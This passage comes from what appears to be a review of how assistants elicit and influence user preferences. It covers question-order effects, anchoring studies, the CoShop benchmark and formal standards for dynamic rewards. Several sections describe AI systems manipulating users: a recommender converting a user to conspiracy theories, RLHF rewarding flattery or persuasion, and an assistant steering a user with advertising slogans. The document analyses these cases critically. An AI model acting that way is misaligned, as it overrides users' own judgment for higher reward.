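| Many or almost all white people dislike black people / the reverse | 42% / 46% | 54% / 56% | 17.9% / 19.8% |
| Pete Rose / Joe Jackson should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 66% / 48% | 54% / 36% | 34.2% / 19.0% |

*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) extended the analysis to 70 national surveys, each of 651 to 3,006 people. A project summary on the grants website Grantome describes the order effects in these surveys as large and significant. The static model is therefore wrong about many pairs of questions, though not necessarily all. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* tested two well-known order effects on 25,640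 people in 12 countries and found them only where certain conditions held.

### What an order effect refutes

An order effect shows that at least one of the test's two assumptions is false. Either the first question changed u, or the second answer depended on the first question or answer in some other way, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some people might repeat their first answer when asked a second question. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that this can produce an order effect even if nobody's attitudes change. Suppose a third of the people in the Clinton and Gore poll gave the same answer twice regardless of what they thought, and the rest answered each question afresh. Gore's rating in second position would be two thirds of 76% plus one third of Clinton's 53%, which is 68%. Clinton's would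 be 61%. The actual figures were 67% and 59%, so repeated answers could explain most of the effect without any change in attitudes.

Repetition cannot explain the poll on racial hostility. It would pull the two figures towards each other, but both rose by about ten points or more. Kang adds that, across the surveys that Wang and colleagues analysed, the size of the order effects had almost no correlation (0.04) with what repetition predicts. Other explanations are compatible with fixed attitudes. For example, someone who has just said that many black people dislike white people may feel it unfair not to say that many white people dislike black people.

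Wang and Busemeyer think that answering a question changes the person's state of mind. They represent a person's belief as an arrow, and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's direction, so the closer the arrow is to the direction, the more probable the answer. After the person answers, the arrow points in the direction of their answer. In one illustration, the person has a 70% chance of saying "yes" about Clinton if asked about him first, and a 96% chance of saying "yes" about Gore if asked about him first. The directions for the two men are 45 degrees apart, so after answering about one man, the person has a 50% chance of saying "yes" about the other.

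The mathematics comes from quantum mechanics, but as Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015) point out in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, nobody claims that quantum physics explains how the brain works. They also show that the simplest versions of the model, which represent each answer as a single direction, fail on most of the available data. More complicated versions might still work.

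The quantum model predicts that the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other should be the same in both orders, which is known as the QQ equality. In the first three Gallup polls, the shares differ by less than two percentage points, and Wang and colleagues found strong support for the equality in the larger set of surveys. The Hall of Fame poll is an exception, with shares of 34% and 19%. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this to the background information that came with each question. Before asking about Rose, the pollster mentioned charges that he had gambled on baseball, and before asking about Jackson, charges that he had taken money to fix the 1919 World Series. People learned facts from these questions, and those facts, as well as the first answer, could influence the second answer.

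However, the QQ equality can also result from some people repeating their first answer, so it is not evidence that attitudes changed. Those people never give two different answers, and everyone else gives different answers equally often in both orders. The polls therefore show that the static model needs repair, but a designer could repair it either by letting u change or by letting answers depend on earlier ones.

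Asking the first question again can provide more evidence. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 people about one issue, then another, and then the first again. Their theory predicts that people will repeat an answer if asked again immediately, but may change it after a question on a related issue, and they report that the results support this. However, *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) notes that some people change their answer and others repeat it. People may repeat an answer they remember even though their opinion has changed, or change their answer by mistake when their opinion hasn't. A longer delay reduces the influence of memory and shows whether the change lasts.

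### Shifts that fade

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, studied how long preferences stay changed after a decision. They had 28 students imagine that they were waiting for a job offer and rate features of jobs, such as working in a cubicle, from −5 to 5. The students then chose between two jobs. The job at Bonnie's Best paid $1,400 a year more and offered more holiday. The one at Splendor offered a private office and a commute of 18 minutes instead of 35.

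When the students rated the features again straight after choosing, the advantages of their chosen job seemed better to them and its drawbacks less serious. The opposite happened for the job they had turned down. The ratings favoured the chosen job by an average of 0.41 points before the students saw the offers and 0.95 points just after they chose. A week later, the researchers told the students that both companies had moved out of state and asked them to rate the features again. The average was then 0.10, which was not significantly different from the starting level.

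In earlier experiments, most of this shift happened before people announced their decision, so it was not just a way of justifying a choice already made. Simon and colleagues think that people exaggerate their preferences to make a difficult choice feel easier. The shifts amplified people's existing preferences and did not reverse them.

A second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, measured the ratings again within 15 minutes:

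| | Before | Straight after choosing | 10–15 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of jobs | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Second pair of jobs | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

Simon and colleagues emphasise that preferences had returned to where they started in three of the four groups of choosers. The exception was the largest group, the 63% who chose Bonnie's Best, so the average for the first pair had hardly fallen. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

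Some changes in the first experiment also seemed to last longer. Students rated how important each feature was, from 0 to 8. For the features that counted against their chosen job, the average fell from 5.7 to 4.6 when they made the decision, and was still only 4.8 a week later. The other ratings showed no significant difference, but with 28 students, that is weak evidence that those ratings had fully recovered. The jobs were also imaginary, so the students didn't have to live with their choices.

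Even a temporary shift can mislead an assistant. If it asks how much someone dislikes commuting just after they have chosen a job with a short commute, it will get an exaggerated answer. That answer may predict what they will do in the next few minutes, but the assistant should not store it and use it to choose a flat for them next month.

### Arbitrary starting points that last

Other experiments have found changes that persist. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed six products to 55 business students. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. A random draw decided whether one of these answers would lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The table compares the fifth of students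 with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest:

| Product | Average price, lowest digits | Average price, highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $9 | $26 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16 | $56 |
| Average wine | $9 | $28 |
| Rare wine | $12 | $38 |

Students whose social security numbers ended in high digits offered about three times as much for a keyboard as students with low digits, though the digits have nothing to do with a person's taste in keyboards. Both groups still offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball and more for the rare wine than for the average one, and over 95% of the students ranked these pairs in that order. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the general level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

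They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If a question leads them to agree to pay $25 for the average wine, they must then value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Each later answer fits with the earlier ones, so a system that uses the static model will not detect a problem. It will rank the wines correctly, but if it has to decide whether to buy a keyboard for $40, it will buy one for a typical student with high digits and not for one with low digits.

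To rule out the students' limited knowledge of the products as the explanation, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to an unpleasant noise. They then asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then stated nine times how much they would have to be paid to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. On average, those who had heard the 50-cent figure asked for 60 cents, those who had heard the 10-cent figure asked for 40, and those who had heard no figure asked for 44. All of them knew exactly what the noise was like, and the researchers report that the effect did not wear off with experience.

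These experiments lasted less than an hour, but Yoon and Fong (2019) followed people for longer in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*. In their main study, 150 students considered buying six products at a random price, then stated the most they would pay, and stated it again four or eight weeks later. The random price still influenced their later answers, though less strongly. In another study, some participants considered the random price but waited a week before stating their own. It affected them as strongly as it affected those who had stated a price at once, so people weren't simply sticking to an earlier answer.

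Low random prices had a more lasting effect than high ones. A week after considering a high price, people were willing to pay about as much as those who had never considered one. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that studies of how random numbers influence preferences have had inconsistent results.

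A transition model could allow for both kinds of result by making the shift in utility at time t after a question

shift(t) = a + b · e^(−t/τ)

Here a is the part that lasts, b is the part that fades, and τ sets how quickly it fades. The job ratings suggest a small a, at least for most of the students, while the random prices suggest that a can be well above zero. The difference may arise because students already know how they feel about long commutes, but few people know exactly what a keyboard is worth to them. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are unfamiliar, or when people keep returning to a decision after making it.

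Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, provide some evidence about unfamiliar choices. To make the choices new to all 84 students, they used unpleasant sounds that varied in loudness, length and how many points the listener earned. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and another also heard them. Two more groups chose between sounds, one facing easy choices and the other real trade-offs. Preferences became stable fastest in the group that faced trade-offs.

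In preference elicitation, the most informative questions tend to be difficult trade-offs between equally good strategies. If Hoeffler and Ariely are right, these may also be the questions most likely to give a new user a lasting preference. The user's answers would then become more consistent during the interview, and the system could easily wrongly treat this as evidence that it had found out what they had wanted all along.

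### Users who learn what they want

Changing the user can also be the purpose of a conversation. Someone buying their first pair of hiking boots may not know that boots come in different widths, or that the depth of the tread affects where they can walk safely. Asking what tread depth they prefer is pointless until someone explains it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, model shoppers like this with a system they call CoPref, which sorts the features of a product into three types:

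| Type of feature | Example | What helps the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question |
| Experience | Whether a coat has sequins | Seeing examples |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

Each simulated user has a target item in mind, x\*, and a set Sₜ of the features on which they have formed a preference by turn t. Sₜ starts small. When the assistant mentions a feature in a way that suits the feature's type, the feature joins the set, and the user then prefers the target's value for it. Asking about a credence feature does not add it to the set, but explaining it does.

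Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, people could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The features they needed help with varied greatly from person to person.

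These figures show that people can usually say something after getting help. But the researchers counted any written preference as a success. They did not test whether people would have answered as often if asked a second time without help, or whether the choice of examples influenced the answer. If a shopper with no view on necklines sees three sweaters and likes the V-neck best, a different three might have led to a different preference.

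The researchers then built a benchmark, CoShop, from real clothing purchases and ratings of films and books. An assistant talks to a simulated user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items and recommends five. The user picks one, judging only by the features they have preferences on at that point, and the assistant succeeds if that item is the target. In the film section, the average user starts with preferences on fewer than two of about 88 features.

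Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 94.3% when it received all of the user's preferences at the start to 27.6% when it had to help the user develop them. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any section. Assistants tended to ask too many questions and teach users too little, and their recommendations often left out or misdescribed the features that would have helped the user recognise the target. These were bigger problems than finding suitable items. The size of the fall depends on the design of the simulated users, because the designers decided which features each user could not discuss without help.

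Saracay and colleagues describe their users as constructing preferences, but the target never changes. If the target is a wool sweater, a user who forms a preference about fabric will always prefer wool. The assistant's explanations and examples can make the user more aware of that preference but can't change it. In POMDP terms, the hidden state consists of a constant x\* and Sₜ, which depends on what the assistant does. Sₜ can only grow, because the model also assumes that users never forget a preference or change their minds. The fixed target makes the benchmark easy to score, since there is always one right answer, but it leaves out cases like the students whose social security numbers influenced the prices they would pay.

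CoPref also shows how an order effect can arise without any change in what the user ultimately wants. A shopper asked about fabric before hearing the explanation will answer "I don't know", and one who hears the explanation first will answer "wool". The order test would reject the static model, although both shoppers have the same target throughout.

### When adaptive questioning loses its advantage

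Systems that choose each question based on earlier answers are vulnerable if those answers go out of date. Keswani and colleagues tested this in their 2024 simulations. Each simulated person chose between options by weighing several features, and changed their weights once during an interview of up to 50 comparisons. Some narrowed their preferences to a single feature, some began with one feature and added the rest, and others switched to an unrelated set of weights. The simulations compared two adaptive methods with a program that picked its questions at random.

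Before the change, both adaptive methods predicted people's choices better than the random one. Their performance afterwards depended on the number of features and the timing of the change. With five features, the better adaptive method usually recovered. If people simplified their preferences after ten comparisons, it was ahead of random questioning again within another ten, and even after a switch to unrelated weights it took no more than 20 on average. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, the adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen questions using early answers that no longer reflected the person's preferences.

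Adaptive questioning also lost much of its advantage when the system's model of how people decide was wrong. For example, the model might add up weighted features when people actually follow rules such as giving priority to anyone over 50. Adaptive questioning did little better than random questioning when the mismatch was large, or when people relied on many features that were missing from the model.

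In these simulations, preferences changed at a set time regardless of what the program asked, so the results show how much a change hurts performance but not how often questions cause one. None of the methods allowed for change, and all gave old and new answers equal weight. A system with a good transition model would give the old answers less weight and might recover faster.

If questions do cause the changes, two users who start with the same preferences may end up with different ones in an adaptive interview, because they give different first answers by chance and then receive different questions. The system would infer that they had differed all along. It could not check this with the order test, which requires a random order, because the order in an adaptive interview depends on the answers. A designer could get round this by asking every user the same few questions in a random order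 before the adaptive part begins.

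## Which utility the final decision should serve

A designer can measure how much questions change people by randomly withholding some of them, but must still choose which version of the user the final decision should serve. This choice doesn't arise in the static model because its u never changes.

Suppose a user is choosing between two flats, and an assistant knows that they value flat A at 0.7 and flat B at 0.4. It also knows that one particular question would raise B to 0.9 and leave A unchanged. In Boutilier's model this question would be worthless, because the assistant already knows u and has nothing to learn. If preferences can change, the value of the question depends on the standard:

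| Standard | Deliver A | Ask, then deliver B |
|---|---|---|
| The user's initial utility | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| The user's final utility | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The average of the two | 0.7 | 0.65 |

An assistant that serves the final utility should ask the question and deliver B, provided that asking lowers utility by less than 0.2. If it serves the initial utility instead, it should deliver A. If the final utility has weight w and the initial utility has weight 1 − w, B scores 0.4 + 0.5w, so it beats A when w is above 0.6.

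The assistant's question could be "Did you know that B is ten minutes' walk from your office?", which tells the user something true and new. Or it could repeat a slogan from the landlord's adverts, "Don't you deserve a home like B?" Many people would want the assistant to deliver B in the first case and A in the second, but the utilities are the same in both. More answers would only confirm that the user values B at 0.4 before the question and 0.9 after it. If the assistant asked which utility should count, the user might well choose the initial one before hearing the question about B and the final one after hearing it.

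If the designer models beliefs and values separately, the fact changes a belief and the slogan changes a value. But the designer still has to decide that only changes of belief should count, and that rule would also exclude the new taste of someone who comes to love opera by going to it.

### When the reward function can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced a formal model of this problem, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

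- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of cognitive states of the person, θ, which cover preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events
- a set of actions, a
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the chance of each new pair of states after an action
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every cognitive state.

The reward function a person has in any cognitive state can be used to evaluate any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and how its actions change them, so nothing is hidden, unlike in a POMDP. The difficulties they find therefore do not come from uncertainty about the user.

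They call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially gives doing nothing a reward of 10 and seeing the theories −100. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives them 100 and doing nothing −100. He changes back as soon as the system stops. Over three steps, the totals are:

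| Who evaluates | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

Carroll and colleagues then tell another story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into a workout. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Someone might side with the later Diana but the earlier Bob. No rule that depends only on the states, transitions and rewards can do both, because these are identical in the two stories.

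Including θ in the state turns the changing rewards into a single fixed one only if the designer also specifies which θ evaluates each step. The most natural choice is the θ the person has at that step. This is the second row of Bob's table, where the system converts him.

### Eight standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The last column applies each of them to the flats, ignoring the cost of asking.

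| Standard | What it maximises | The flats |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reward according to the person at each step | Ask, deliver B |
| Final | Reward according to the person at the end | Ask, deliver B |
| Initial | Reward according to the person at the start | Deliver A |
| Natural shifts | Reward according to the person they would have been without the system | Deliver A |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, without altering how the person's preferences develop | Deliver A |
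| Myopic | Reward from the next step only | Deliver A |
| Privileged | Reward according to one cognitive state that the designer selects | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | No single total: every reachable cognitive state must find the policy at least as good as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one and worse for none | Depends on what inaction means |

The real-time and final standards reward the assistant for influencing the user, whether it uses the fact or the slogan. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods come close to applying these standards. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time resembles the real-time standard, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, which earlier recommendations may have changed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final standard, because people rate an answer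 after reading it, so a model can earn a better rating by flattering or persuading them.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the real-time standard will always favour influence if the system plans far enough ahead. The proof covers permanent changes that lead to a higher average reward than the person could have without them. If the assistant had to find the user a flat every month, converting them to B would gain 0.2 a month. Even if the campaign annoyed the user enough to lose 1, five months of gains would make up for it. Planning only one step ahead removes this incentive but can create others. A news site that optimises only for the next click will show clickbait, even though this makes readers lose trust in the site.

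Scoring by the initial utility does not prevent influence either. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he loses interest. The system can even push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he is.

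Under the natural-shifts and constrained standards, an assistant forgoes any improvement in people's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. This is a serious loss for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change the user. In the flats example, none of the initial, natural-shifts, constrained and myopic standards gives the assistant a reason to mention the walk to the office.

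ParetoUD is meant to avoid favouring one of a person's different selves over another, but its result depends on what would happen if the assistant did nothing. If the user would rent A without help, B fails because the initial self prefers A, so the assistant must deliver A. If the user would otherwise have no flat, which is worth 0, both A and B pass. The standard then does not choose between them, because the initial self prefers A and the final self prefers B. For Bob and Diana, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues present ParetoUD as cautious and acknowledge that it will often rule out everything useful.

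Once a designer has picked a standard that scores whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it. Carroll and colleagues prove this by storing the history in the state and giving the full score as reward at the end. The proof holds whether the standard favours converting Bob or leaving him alone.

### Preferences that change on a fixed schedule

A system has no incentive to change a user's preferences if its actions cannot affect them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated assistance game in which the user's preference can differ in every round, but the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins.

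Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods for the user and the assistant in this setting. With these methods, the pair's average reward over many rounds is at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share if a standard assumption about computational complexity holds.

The fixed schedule suits preferences that change with the seasons or the user's age. It cannot represent the example of the flats, because B's value would have to rise on a set date or not at all, whatever the assistant asked. It also makes the real-time standard look harmless, because the assistant cannot score higher by making the user easier to please.

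Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that their guarantee fails if preferences can respond to earlier play. In one game, the user has three possible preferences but only two actions to signal them with, and the user and assistant score a point when the assistant identifies the preference. An opponent who picks each preference after studying the previous rounds can hold them to half a point per round. The best fixed strategies would have earned at least two thirds, so the pair falls short by at least a sixth of a point per round however long it plays.

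This is a worst case, since real users do not change their minds to make their assistants fail. The comparison also treats the sequence of preferences as given, although different actions by the assistant might have led to different preferences. An assistant could therefore do well on this measure even if it influenced the user in ways the user would have rejected.

### Approval before and after

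Policy designers face the same choice of standard. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges (ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options), proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people afterwards judge themselves better off for it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, examines this test and an objection that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later raised. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone values. If a nudge leads to such an experience, people may approve of the nudge only because their values have changed.

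Pettigrew gives the example of a person who slightly prefers to remain child-free but who, after adopting, would love the child so much that they would prefer being a parent. If the government nudged them into adopting, they would be glad afterwards. The user who heard the landlord's slogan would also be glad to have flat B.

The later self can also regret whichever option the user chooses. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until the book falls short of them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

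Relying on the earlier self's approval would block the unwanted nudge towards adoption, but it would also give authority to someone who may not understand the options. Paul argues that you cannot grasp some experiences until you have had them. If becoming a parent is one of these, a childless person's utility for it may be a poor guide to what it would be worth to them, even if an assistant measured that utility perfectly.

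Pettigrew shows that requiring approval both before and after can fail too, though it seems safer. The table gives illustrative utilities for two people considering adoption. Both would keep their present values if they remained child-free.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
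| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers adoption at both times, so adoption passes the double test. But if they adopt, they will value their life at only 12, while if they remain child-free, they will continue to value it at 120. Pettigrew concludes that they should remain child-free and live with a slight regret, because what matters is how each life would seem to the person living it, not whether they would prefer it to the alternative.

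This argument depends on comparing utilities between different selves. If these two lives were the only outcomes and we put each self on Boutilier's scale, parenthood would score 1 and the child-free life 0 both before and after adoption. The fall from 128 to 12 would disappear, and we could not recover it from answers to standard gambles.

### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew's solution treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, for whom the present self decides. The utility of an outcome o is a weighted average of the utilities that the selves who exist in that outcome assign to it:

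U(o) = Σᵢ αᵢ · Uᵢ(o)

Suppose the present self has weight ¾ and the future self ¼. For the unhappy parent, adoption scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for remaining child-free. For the happy parent, adoption scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, more than the 12 for remaining child-free. Pettigrew's revised test is whether a nudge serves these combined utilities both before and after it happens.

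The revised test gives the expected answer for the unhappy parent, but under it the nudge towards adoption is also acceptable for the happy one, which Pettigrew had earlier said seems illegitimate. With these numbers, adoption wins if the future self has a weight of more than about 3%. The more an influence makes someone love the result, the less weight their future self needs for the influence to pass, so an assistant that maximises this average could still have a reason to influence its user. With weights of ¾ and ¼, flat B scores only 0.525, so the assistant delivers A whether it would influence the user with a fact or a slogan.

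Within limits, people can reasonably choose different weights. Pettigrew suggests that the weights could reflect how closely two selves are connected, for example by shared memories and values, or by sacrifices that one made for the other. A person must normally give each self some weight, but a self with morally abhorrent values may get none.

An assistant could try to infer these weights from what people say and have chosen before. But Pettigrew acknowledges that many people have never set them. Asking someone how much their future self should count may then create the weight, just as asking about an unfamiliar outcome may create a utility.

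### What a fully informed person would want

Another proposal is to serve the preferences the user would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. Philosophers have long discussed such ideal observers, who are "fully informed and vividly imaginative", impartial and calm. The two questions about flat B differ under this standard, because an ideally informed user would know about the walk to the office and, presumably, ignore the slogan.

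Nobody can question the idealised person, so a designer has to predict what they would say, and the prediction depends on what counts as good reasoning. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who could pay £200 a month into a pension but pays £140, because they care much less about their retired self than about their present one. The idealised person would pay more if caring less is a reasoning error, but not if it is a legitimate preference. Economists and philosophers disagree about which it is.

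If Paul is right that only parents can know what parenthood is like, full information about it would require becoming a parent, which may also change the person's values. The informed person could then differ from the one who asked for advice in values as well as knowledge. If the result also depends on the order in which the person learns things, there could be several informed versions of them, who disagree.

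Serving an ideal utility also does not guarantee that the real user will come to share it. Carroll and colleagues treat the proposal to serve an ideal utility as a version of their privileged standard. A system that follows this standard can still drive people away from the preferences it serves, as in the case of the poet.

### Letting users set the terms

A less ambitious standard draws on Kahneman's suggestion that people have preferences about the context in which they answer. Users could tell the assistant when to ask and which answers to trust, for example, "Ask me about big purchases in the morning, and ignore what I tell you in the shop." They could also authorise some kinds of influence, such as facts about a flat's location, and refuse others, such as advertising. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity,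 and could do so by spending time with a light-hearted friend. This wish about how to change is not part of Giang's present values or the later ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such wishes explicitly, because its reward functions do not evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

The instructions also come from the user as she is at a particular time. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant always follows the first instruction, Alice can never legitimately change her mind, and if it always follows the latest, she cannot bind herself. She could choose a context in which to decide which instruction it should follow, but that choice might also depend on when she makes it.

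A designer could instead limit the kinds of influence allowed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD for favouring inaction and argue that influence is unavoidable, so systems should keep it within bounds. Their limits include:

- The person's preferences must stay close to those they would have had under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total.
- The system must not increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
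- The person must not, by their final preferences, regret what happened by more than a set amount.

In the flats example, both questions raise B by 0.5. A cap of 0.4 on each change would block both the fact and the slogan, and a cap of 0.6 would allow both. The rule about factual error would block a lie about B, but it would allow a slogan that creates no false belief. It would also allow a one-sided selection of true facts, such as mentioning the short walk but not the nightclub downstairs. The final self would approve of B after either question. Kanwal and Tran describe their limits as "not uniquely correct" and leave the baseline and the size of the caps open. For a teaching system, they suggest comparing its influence with that of a human tutor rather than with no teaching.

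*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to whole societies, whose values can drift, change between generations or shift abruptly. A system that serves the preferences it infers today does not account for these changes.

Even when its questions are limited, the assistant can choose permitted ones that move the user in a convenient direction. A designer could remove this incentive by using separate rules for questions and decisions. The assistant would value each question as if answering it could not change u, then serve whatever utility the user has after answering. Its questions might still shift the user's preferences by accident, but it would gain nothing by planning such shifts. In the flats example, the assistant already knows u and sees no value in asking anything, so it delivers A without the user ever hearing about the ten-minute walk.
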